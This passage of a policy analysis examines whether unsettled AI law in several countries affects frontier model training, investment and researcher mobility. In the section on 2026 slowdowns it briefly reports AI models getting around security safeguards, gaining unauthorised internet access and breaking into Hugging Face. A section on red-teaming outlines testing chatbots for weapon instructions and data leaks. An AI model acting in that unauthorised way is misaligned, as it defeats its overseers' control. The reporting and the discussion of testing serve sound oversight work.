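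The ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now, but in February 2026 the government introduced binding rules on labelling AI-generated content by amending regulations under an older law. An Indian developer can therefore face new duties at short notice even if parliament never passes an AI act. So far the government has used these powers to regulate AI services rather than the training of models.

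India has also paid for model training. In March 2024, the same month as the advisory, it approved a five-year AI programme worth 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion). In April 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model and promised it access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips. Sarvam announced a model with 105 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in February 2026. For a company like Sarvam, the state's decision to supply chips probably mattered more than any doubt about future rules.

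Japan has settled on a light law. Under its AI promotion act, which took full effect in September 2025, the government must support research, and officials can investigate harmful uses and advise companies. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the act sets no fines. Since 2019, Japanese copyright law has also allowed developers to train on other people's works, within limits, which removes much of the legal doubt about training that remains in many other countries. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up that develops new ways to build and combine models, raised about $135 million in November 2025, too soon after the act took full effect to credit it with the investment.

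### South Korea after January 2026

Of the five countries, only South Korea has recently brought a promised AI law with penalties into force. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must label AI-generated content and take extra care with "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in healthcare or hiring. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53, have additional safety duties. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year.

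Companies now knew there would be a law, but not exactly what it meant. In November a lawyer, Kang Ji-won, criticised the act for not making clear who had which duties, according to ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026). In December the employers' federation asked the government to extend the pause on fines, which ends in January 2027, because the detailed criteria were still not final (김 (2026), in *경총 "AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야"…중소·스타트업도 "준비 안 됐다"*). Small companies and start-ups also said they were not ready.

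Companies also did not know how long the rules would stay the same. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the act, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Others would make the law easier to follow, for example by exempting simple edits, such as colour correction, from the labelling rules. The outlook for developers of general-purpose models is more stable than the number of bills suggests, because a study group run by the science ministry has drafted reforms that would keep regulation of these models to a minimum, according to 박 (2026), in *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥…에이전트는 현재 법제로*.

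Meanwhile, Korean companies built larger models. In 2025 the government had started a competition to develop models that could rival the leading American and Chinese ones, with a planned budget of about 530 billion won ($390 million). SK Telecom's entry grew from 519 billion parameters to 688 billion between the first and second rounds. The co-head of LG AI Research said a much larger model was a necessary strategic choice because small ones could not close the gap with global technology companies (안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

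Another entrant, Motif, built a model that ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used set of tests. This was the best result for any country other than the United States and China, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). The government still eliminated Motif in August because the judges gave more weight to practical use. The government planned to raise its support for the three remaining teams from around 768 Nvidia B200 chips to about 1,000.

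None of this suggests that the act slowed model development, but there are reasons it would not have done so yet. Officials were not imposing fines, and even the largest fine would be trivial for SK Telecom or LG. The safety duties may not apply to these models. A team running 1,000 B200 chips nonstop at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic would need about three and a half years to reach 10^26 operations.

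The comparison before and after January 2026 is also flawed because South Korea's parliament passed the act in December 2024, before the competition began, so the companies already knew a law was coming when they entered. They were also using government-supplied chips, which makes them poor evidence of what private investors would have done with their own money.

The teams faced a more immediate uncertainty, because in August the ministry had not decided how it would score the third round or whether the project would continue after it. It plans to choose two winners in early 2027, according to 박 (2026) in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*. A team that doesn't know whether judges will favour test scores or practical use may change its research plans, even if the AI Basic Act is clear.

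### Does unsettled law leave developers free or keep them small?

Developers in all five countries could train models without a licence because the rules restrict training so little. This freedom does not depend on the law being unsettled, since settled law can also leave research largely unrestricted. China's filing rules exempt models that the public does not use, and Japan's act places few demands on anyone. A country could therefore make its law much clearer and still leave developers free to train models.

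Having few AI-specific rules has also not been enough to produce many frontier developers. Britain and Canada had fewer such rules than South Korea, yet the best-ranked model from outside the United States and China was Korean. That ranking understates Britain's role because it assigns each model to its owner's country, so Gemini counts as American even though DeepMind does much of its research in London.

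Access to capital and computing power is a likelier reason than unsettled law for some developers staying small. Cohere's case is some evidence that the law matters, since it raised far less than its American competitors and investors may have worried about the Canadian bill. But the United States also has unsettled law, and it has the largest developers in the world. Mistral's September 2025 funding round was roughly four times as large as Cohere's the month before, although the EU's rules were stricter than Canada's and still partly unclear.

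Unclear law could still keep some companies small. A Korean start-up that sells hiring software has to work out whether its product is high-impact, and it may have no legal department. It could reasonably delay the product or choose another field. But such a company usually builds on somebody else's model, so its decision would reduce the use of AI in South Korea more than it would reduce frontier research.

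### Using AI and developing it

Adoption means using AI in an organisation's work, while development means building the models. People often cite evidence about one as if it were about the other. A hospital that forbids its doctors to use a chatbot does not stop DeepMind from training a new model. If thousands of hospitals did the same, developers would lose income and might eventually spend less on research.

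An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, draws on conversations with 25 professionals from Australia, China and the United States. Doctors, teachers and healthcare workers described a "regulatory limbo" in which they knew colleagues were using AI informally but did not know what their institutions allowed. The article argues that Western governments have slowed adoption by treating AI mainly as a risk and dividing responsibility among many regulators, while China has given its institutions clearer direction.

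The conversations are useful evidence that unclear guidance can confuse people at work, but they cannot show how common the problem is. The article is an opinion piece and does not explain how the author chose the 25 people or what the author asked them. Some of the confusion came from employers' policies, which a hospital could clarify without waiting for a new law. The article does not describe any developer that delayed a training run or any investor that refused to fund one.

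To estimate the effect of regulation on AI adoption, Ion's thesis compares the share of businesses using AI in France, where the EU AI Act applies, with the share in Britain, before and after the Act came into force in 2024. After controlling for governance, innovation and digital capacity, Ion found that French adoption was 35 percentage points lower than the comparison with Britain would predict, but the result was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.089).

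The estimate is too unreliable to support a conclusion. Before Ion added the controls, the effect was reversed, with French businesses doing better than British ones. The size is also implausible, because official figures cited in the thesis put British adoption at only 15% in September 2024. Those figures show British adoption rising over the previous year, whereas the dataset behind the estimate shows it falling sharply. An analyst had compiled that dataset from other sources and posted it online.

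The thesis also has only one year of data after the Act came into force, and the Act's first bans did not apply until February 2025, so any effect in 2024 would have come from businesses preparing for the law or worrying about it. British businesses faced uncertainty too, because their government had just promised a bill, so the thesis does not compare clear law with unclear law.

The official British survey gives little sign that regulation was the main obstacle to adopting AI. Businesses most often mentioned difficulty finding a use for it, a lack of expertise and cost, each at about 6%. Adoption rates, however accurate, also don't measure frontier research. When a French bank starts using Gemini, France's adoption rate rises even though the model is built elsewhere.

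## Does legal uncertainty change what researchers work on, and where?

Researchers can respond to unclear law in ways that don't appear in a company's accounts. Those who fear a lawsuit can drop a project and start another within a week, and those who expect a travel ban can take a job abroad before it takes effect. Researchers also have less protection than their employers. A large developer can pay lawyers and survive a fine, but a doctoral student who loses access to a model may lose a year's work.

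### Export controls on foreign staff

The deemed-export rule applies to a company's own staff as well as its customers. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague in the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. If a company needs a licence to send a chip design to India, it also needs one to show the design to an Indian engineer in Texas. The rule mainly affects people on temporary visas, because naturalised citizens and permanent residents are exempt, according to *Deemed exports*, a page from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

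The directive of June 2026 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Fable or Mythos. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It disabled both models for all customers but did not say in its statement whether American staff could still use them internally.

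Foreign researchers had reason to be unsure whether the order applied to them. Anthropic said it covered "any foreign national", whereas Mayer Brown uses the term "foreign person", which in export law normally excludes permanent residents. An employee with a green card could not tell from the company's statement whether the ban applied. The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* analysed it.

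It was also unclear whether the deemed-export rule covered the use of an AI model at all. The rule applies when a company "releases" technology to somebody. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a model's answers are released to the user, but the letter restricted the models themselves. BIS has said potential access to technology is not a release. No court settled the question before the government withdrew the order.

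Anthropic's foreign staff regained permission to use Mythos 5 after two weeks, before most customers did. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Secretary ended the licence requirement for a list of trusted partners and for the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. Two weeks is too short to show whether foreign researchers would have changed jobs or projects if the restriction had lasted.

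Chipmakers, defence contractors and universities have employed foreign researchers under the deemed-export rule for decades. They write technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS expects such a plan to cover staff screening, training and information security. A laboratory that knew a model would need a licence could prepare a plan before building the model. One that expects another sudden letter might instead hire fewer foreign researchers or keep them away from its best models. There is no public evidence that any American laboratory has done this, but it would be hard to detect from outside.

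The export rules also give researchers on temporary visas a reason to prefer work they can publish. BIS says that research needs no export licence if it uses publicly available information or is fundamental research, meaning that scientists ordinarily publish and share the results widely. This would usually exempt a university group studying an open-weight model, but it might not exempt a company's unpublished training methods. The exemption could therefore move some researchers away from the frontier without reducing the total amount of AI research.

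### China's travel limits

In little more than a year, China's limits on AI researchers' travel grew from advice into a permission system. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, citing data leaks, technology theft and recruitment by rivals, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. A year later, officials summoned two Manus co-founders from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing, then told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

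By May 2026, some AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). It was unclear whether officials chose people by seniority or role (Nusca, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, 2026). In September the requirement began to cover the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026), a Taiwanese account of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that officials planned to include more people over time.

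China also has a published rule on exit bans, State Council Order No. 841, in force since 15 September 2026. It lets authorities stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology-export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan, writing for the law firm Han Kun, stress that a person's job or employer alone does not justify a ban. Authorities must normally give written notice of the facts, the legal basis and how to challenge the decision, but they need not do so in national security matters. The order sets no fixed length for this kind of ban.

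On paper, a researcher who follows the export rules may travel, but officials reportedly require even people who have broken no rule to get approval. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian said that security activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong expected outsiders to learn the scope of the order only from individual cases.

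Such limits could keep experienced researchers in China while encouraging younger ones to leave. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists might have to choose early in their careers between staying at home and going abroad. Researchers who do not yet need permission have a reason to leave before it is required. The number of people covered is unclear from both Bloomberg's sources and the published rule, so the size of either effect is unknown.

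The limits can also affect research by people who never emigrate. Song and Guan advise companies to check for export-control problems when a departing employee plans to join a foreign competitor or take part in joint research. A scientist may find it simpler to choose a domestic partner, even when working with a foreign one would be lawful.

### Testing other companies' models

Independent researchers look for flaws that a developer has missed or would rather not discuss. They may try to make a chatbot give instructions for a weapon or reveal private information from its training data. This can look the same as an attack to the developer. Terms of service commonly forbid bypassing safeguards, and a company can close the account of anyone who does.

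In the United States, testers may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against accessing computers without authorisation. Courts have not settled whether breaking a website's terms can count as unauthorised access. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to use fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination, and a federal judge ruled that breaking the sites' terms did not count. The Supreme Court narrowed the law a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*, but left open whether limits in contracts and policies can make access unauthorised.

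Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. Because it concerns security flaws, it also might not protect someone studying whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend those people's accounts (a technical safe harbour). Testers need both because, even if a developer promises not to sue, they can't test a model they have lost access to.

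The risk of losing an account is the better documented of the two. The artist Reid Southen lost access to the image generator Midjourney in late 2023 while showing that it could reproduce scenes from films. When the US Copyright Office refused in October 2024 to exempt AI researchers from a ban on breaking digital locks, it concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control of their platforms, not from the ban.

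Developers have since offered more protection, mostly for the kinds of testing they want. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders to find ways around their safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 reward programme for biological risks offered $25,000, but participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Signatories to the EU's code of practice go further by promising not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as following the developer's disclosure policy. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for other companies, published standard wording that developers can use to authorise good-faith AI research.

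A researcher can therefore search for dangerous abilities with more confidence than in 2024, but may still hesitate to investigate copyright infringement or political bias. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) warn in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* that evaluators working on a company's terms are not truly independent. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing open-weight models on their own computers, where no company can close an account. Those models are some months behind the best closed ones, so the most capable systems may get less independent scrutiny. The evidence for all this is mainly researchers' own reports, and nobody has counted the tests they abandoned.

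### Why rivals are careful about discussing safety

Researchers at competing laboratories could share dangerous findings or agree to delay a risky experiment until they had better safeguards. Under American antitrust law, agreeing to a delay is much riskier than sharing findings. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile when rivals agree to produce less. If several developers agreed to postpone their next models, a customer could argue that they had illegally restricted output. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

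A safety motive may not protect developers who agree to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a case against an engineers' association that forbade its members to compete on price, on the grounds that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. A developer could argue that AI differs from building design, but its lawyers could not be sure that a judge would agree.

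Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

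The suit makes Amodei's caution easier to understand, but it does not show that the companies broke the law. Plaintiffs generally have to show an agreement, and executives can express similar opinions without having made one. Even a weak case costs money to defend and may force a company to hand over internal messages, so its staff have a reason to avoid the subject.

Altman's view also has some support. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic joined Google and Microsoft in founding the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, and in 2025 the two companies tested each other's models and published the results. Antitrust law did not prevent that work. It is more likely to discourage talks about timing, because a joint pause would limit what each company could release, which joint testing does not do.

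The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). The federal antitrust agencies gave similar guidance in 2014, when they announced that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. New guidance could list safety topics that rivals may discuss. But neither guidance nor a government promise not to prosecute would bind private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers, so only Congress could reliably remove the risk of private lawsuits.

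Unclear antitrust law may speed up frontier research. If developers would slow down together but fear that discussing it would break the law, each of them may keep racing. Clearer permission to coordinate could then lead to less frontier training and more safety work. That depends on the companies wanting to slow down, and a company that prefers to race can use antitrust law as an excuse.

### When expected rules pay for research

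The prospect of regulation can also create work. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI in industry, a field that includes testing models for bias, explaining their decisions and protecting privacy. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than building and releasing products. Staff could get more money and time for it by pointing to existing or expected law. For example, they could present a fairness test as preparation for the EU AI Act instead of asking managers to pay for it on ethical grounds.

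The argument worked best in companies that already had strong legal and compliance departments. Start-ups had more trouble supporting responsible-AI work of any kind because they were under pressure to survive. A vague law could therefore increase responsible-AI research at large companies but have little effect at small ones.

Existing law also seems to influence which problems people notice. European practitioners in the reviewed studies often said they had learned about responsible AI through the GDPR. In the four studies that compared concerns, practitioners consistently ranked privacy first, and Deng and colleagues connect this to privacy law. Opinions about fairness and transparency varied much more.

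Some of the spending prompted by expected regulation may pay for paperwork rather than useful research. Deng and colleagues warn of symbolic compliance, in which a company sets up committees and writes documents without changing its products. Ambiguous law can encourage this, because courts may accept procedures as evidence that a company took care. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, companies sometimes made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided the expertise to do it well.

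The review gives good reason to think anticipated law can redirect a company's efforts, but cannot show by how much. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, and staff who persuaded their managers may overestimate how much the legal argument mattered. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments. The review also combines laws in force with laws still to come, so it does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. Few of the studies concerned generative AI, and Deng and colleagues recommend research inside frontier laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. There is little evidence that these laboratories respond in the same way, or that extra safety work takes people away from building more capable models.

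### Do researchers move because of AI law?

The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that AI-talent migration to the United States has dropped 89% since 2017. The article gives no reasons for the fall. The period includes a pandemic, changes in visa policy and rapid growth in China's AI industry, and it began years before any of the AI laws discussed here.

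Researchers already in the United States may stay even when fewer new ones arrive. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. The figures don't show why they stayed.

The best evidence on why researchers move is *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 524 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Professional opportunities were the most common influence on where they would move, followed by lifestyle and culture, the political climate and personal relationships. Just under half considered a country's immigration policies important. AI regulation is not among the main reasons reported.

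That absence is weak evidence about researchers today because the survey took place in 2019, before the EU proposed its AI Act and before China introduced filing for chatbots. Some respondents may also have meant technology policy when they mentioned the political climate. A new survey would have to ask about AI law separately from visas, pay and access to computing power, and distinguish researchers who dislike a strict rule from those who cannot tell what the rule is.

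## How much of the difference between countries comes from regulation?

People who argue about AI law often compare countries, but the comparison doesn't clearly show that regulation holds a country back. The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI and leads in money, computing power and models, while the EU has a long, detailed law and is far behind. But China makes developers file their public chatbots with a regulator and still comes second in computing power and models.

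### Money, chips and models

The investment figures below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. The computing shares combine several estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to trace where AI chips have gone since 2022, and *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, adds a figure for the EU. The model counts are less reliable because they come from a second-hand summary, Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*.

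| | United States | China | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private AI investment, 2025** | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $10–15 billion | $5.9 billion |
| **Newly funded AI companies, 2025** | 1,953 | 161 | At least 247 | 172 |
| **Share of world AI computing power** | 72–75% | 10–15% | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| **Notable models released, 2025** | 50 | About 30 | 1 | 1 |
| **Distance from the best model, late 2026** | Has the best model | Probably less than a year | No model in the top ten in August | 8 points on Epoch AI's index, if Gemini counts as British |

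Stanford HAI gives no total for the EU, but its other figures show that the total is between $10.4 billion and about $15 billion. The lower figure is the combined total for the four EU countries that received the most (France, Germany, Belgium and Sweden). The higher figure covers all of Europe except the United Kingdom, including countries outside the EU such as Switzerland.

Estimates of China's share of computing power depend on the method. The chip records suggest about 10%, while Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large computing clusters suggested 15%.

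The gap between American and Chinese models is harder to measure. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put it at 2.7% in March 2026. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a small difference in test scores can take many months to close.

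Britain has a model near the frontier only if Google DeepMind's Gemini is counted as British rather than American. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 the following month (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, also in *The Epoch Brief*).

Private investment is a poor guide to how much frontier research a country does. Europe raised more private money than China in 2025 but released far fewer notable models. Science Business' *State of AI 2025* attributes the EU's lead in private investment to a drop in Chinese investment. Stanford HAI's investment figures also cover only money that AI companies raise from private investors, so they leave out what Alibaba or Google spends on models from its own profits.

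### Other explanations for the same pattern

American capital markets could account for much of the gap between countries even if regulation had no effect. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025, almost twice as much as all European AI companies together. Worldwide, only 28 of the year's 5,505 private AI deals exceeded $1 billion. If a frontier developer needs several deals of that size, a country whose investors cannot make them will have no frontier developer, however clear or lenient its rules. Even without OpenAI's round, American AI investment would have been about 20 times China's.

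Access to chips matters more for China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. Yam News's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese account of Epoch AI's data, reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power. The average chip there therefore has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. Chinese factories cannot yet make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

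Despite export controls, smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimate. That is roughly a third of the country's computing power, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million chips. Chinese developers also benefit from American models through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates these American contributions from what China could do with its own chips, staff and data. If American companies prevented distillation, the gap between the two countries would probably widen even if Chinese law stayed the same. Ahmed cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation as reasons China may fall behind.

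Export controls are also regulation, but a foreign government imposes them, and their effect comes from how strict they are. They could account for much of China's shortage of computing power even if every Chinese rule were clear. They do not explain Europe's shortage, because European companies can buy American chips and still have less than 5% of the world's computing power.

Government money can hide the effect of a country's rules. Chinese state investment funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, which Stanford HAI's figures for private investment exclude. American companies have received 5.7 times as much private AI investment as Chinese ones since 2013. Adding the Chinese state funds and $20.4 billion of US government contracts and grants reduces the ratio to about 2.5, although the periods do not match exactly. European governments committed only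 about $3.7 billion between 2013 and 2024, including $1.6 billion from Britain, according to Stanford HAI. China could regulate its developers heavily and still have more of them than Europe because the state funds them.

Energy is more likely to hold back Europe than China. A developer with money and chips still needs a site with enough electricity, and European industry pays much more for power than American industry does. Electricity is a small part of the cost of training a model, so a long wait for a grid connection may hold developers back more than a high price. Planning and grid rules can cause such waits, but these rules apply to every large user of power and are separate from the AI Act. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, by Stanford HAI's count. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have only about 5%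 of the world's AI computing power even in 2031. China generates more electricity than any other country, yet Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, found only three of the 60 largest AI data centres there, so power alone is clearly not enough.

The simplest explanation for the difference between countries may be where large technology companies already existed. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They had data centres, customers and large profits before anyone drafted an AI law. China has Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Europe has no technology company of similar size. Older European laws may partly explain why no such company grew there, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google were all founded at least 17 years before the EU enacted the GDPR.

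The United States also has more AI researchers than any other country. Researchers go where there are interesting jobs, and companies open laboratories where there are researchers, so an early lead can last for decades. But new arrivals cannot explain the recent boom, because investment rose sharply while far fewer AI scholars were moving to the country.

### Too few countries and too many differences

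These explanations overlap. American technology giants can pay researchers more because they have large profits, and investors fund new companies partly because one of these giants may buy them. The United States comes first on nearly every measure, so almost any of these explanations would appear to account for its lead.

Four countries are also too few to separate the possible explanations statistically. A regression with a constant and three explanatory variables can fit four countries perfectly, even if none of the three has any effect. This comparison has to consider two features of the law, its strictness and its clarity, and six rival explanations. More countries would help, but the 27 EU members share one AI Act, so they do not provide 27 separate tests of it.

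Comparisons over time are no more reliable. American private AI investment grew by 160% in 2025, compared with 32% in China and 7% in Europe. In the same year, the federal government revoked its main AI order and Congress fought over whether to block state laws. These figures are only very weak evidence that legal confusion attracts investors.

Britain and the EU offer the closest comparison because both can buy American chips and neither has a technology giant of its own, but only the EU has the AI Act. Britain received about $85 of private AI investment per person in 2025, while the EU received at most $33. The Act could contribute to this gap, but investment also varies widely among countries under the same law. Belgium received about $100 per person, Sweden just over $90 and Germany about $47. A single large deal can distort the figure for a small country, but the Act applies equally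 in Belgium and Germany, so it cannot explain the twofold difference between them.

Between 2013 and 2024, France and Germany together received about 13% less private AI investment than Britain. In 2025, when the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect, they received about 40% more than Britain. Mistral's funding round in September accounts for much of the change, although the two countries would still have been slightly ahead without it. Because one company had such a large effect, the figures are not good evidence that the Act attracted money. They do count against the idea that investors fled to Britain to escape it.

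Choosing Britain over the EU would have done little to avoid the EU's AI Act, which applies to any company that offers its models in the EU. A London developer with customers in Paris has to comply. If the Act discourages investment in such companies, some of the lost investment will show up in the British investment figures.

### A slowdown that unclear law did not cause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on AI legislation that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. According to the passage on the delay, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic mainly wanted more time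 to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that "we undertook it proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He did not mention unclear law in that passage. He called six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

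The delay in Anthropic's training began in the month when Democrats won control of Congress and California published proposals for testing models during training. An analyst who had only a chart of training runs could easily misread the timing and conclude that the company was waiting for clearer rules.

Other pauses in 2026 were responses to unauthorised actions by models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI had already committed to a two-week pause in one type of training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped work in some training environments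 while it installed better monitoring.

The influence of expected law is harder to rule out. In his essay, Amodei proposes legislation to slow frontier development and describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following it. The company may have hoped that its example would persuade Congress. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and was due for a break anyway. If so, the delay set the company back less than it appeared to. All of these motives differ from postponing a project because the law is unclear.

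### Burdensome rules, clear rules or no rules yet

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, believes heavy rules reduce investment in AI. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* argues that European law takes engineers and money away from American developers while their Chinese competitors face no similar burden at home. Its main example is Meta, which spent 590,000 engineering hours, equivalent to 355 people working for a year, on complying with the Digital Markets Act. ITIF also calculates that the EU took $6.7 billion from American technology companies in 2024, and that American companies have paid 83% of all fines under the GDPR.

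These are real costs, but none of the figures measures AI investment. The 355 engineers equaled about half a percent of Meta's staff. The $6.7 billion equaled about 6% of American private AI investment in 2024, and that investment then more than doubled. It might have grown even faster without the fines, but ITIF provides no comparison to show this.

The figures also concern competition and privacy law, which ITIF treats as part of the same burden as the AI Act. European competition rules fall mainly on large American companies, so if anything they should have helped European developers catch up. In its claim about China, ITIF overlooks the filing rules. It also expected the AI Act to become fully enforceable in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the duties on high-risk systems.

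Abiri reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Abiri argues that governments have convinced themselves they must give up safety rules to win a race, a belief the paper calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Clear rules, in Abiri's view, reduce uncertainty, and "investment flows toward regulated markets, not away from them". On this reading, Europe's problem would be badly designed or unfinished rules, and deregulation would make it worse.

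The investment figures are a serious problem for this view. The United States has fewer AI rules than the EU but received almost 14 times as much private AI investment as all of Europe. Abiri could answer that American investors rely on other clear laws, such as contract and share laws, or that good AI rules would raise investment further. But then the figures no longer support the claim that regulation attracts money. The claim is also hard to disprove if anyone can call a rule "badly designed" whenever investment falls after it.

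Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and cites a review that found these rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That finding is a reason to doubt ITIF's warnings, but it doesn't show that regulation is beneficial.

Abiri also argues that sacrificing safety for speed is pointless because technical leads disappear quickly. The evidence is that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But Stanford HAI estimated a slightly larger gap for March 2026, and the reports from November suggest China was losing ground.

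Others think it is too early to decide what the rules should be. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments may stifle useful work or lock in poor rules if they act on incomplete information, but may act too late if they wait for certainty. They want governments to prepare by collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers, building the ability to test models and hiring people who understand the technology. They expect these steps to place only a negligible burden on companies and most of the cost to fall on taxpayers, but they don't estimate either amount.

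This approach gives the government an option to wait, much like the one a company has before it makes a large investment. The drawback is that companies face uncertainty while the government keeps its options open. Knowing that officials are preparing to regulate, but not what they will do, gives a developer little help in planning a data centre. Winter and Bullock's plan might improve the eventual rules, but this regulatory ambiguity would remain for as long as the plan lasted.

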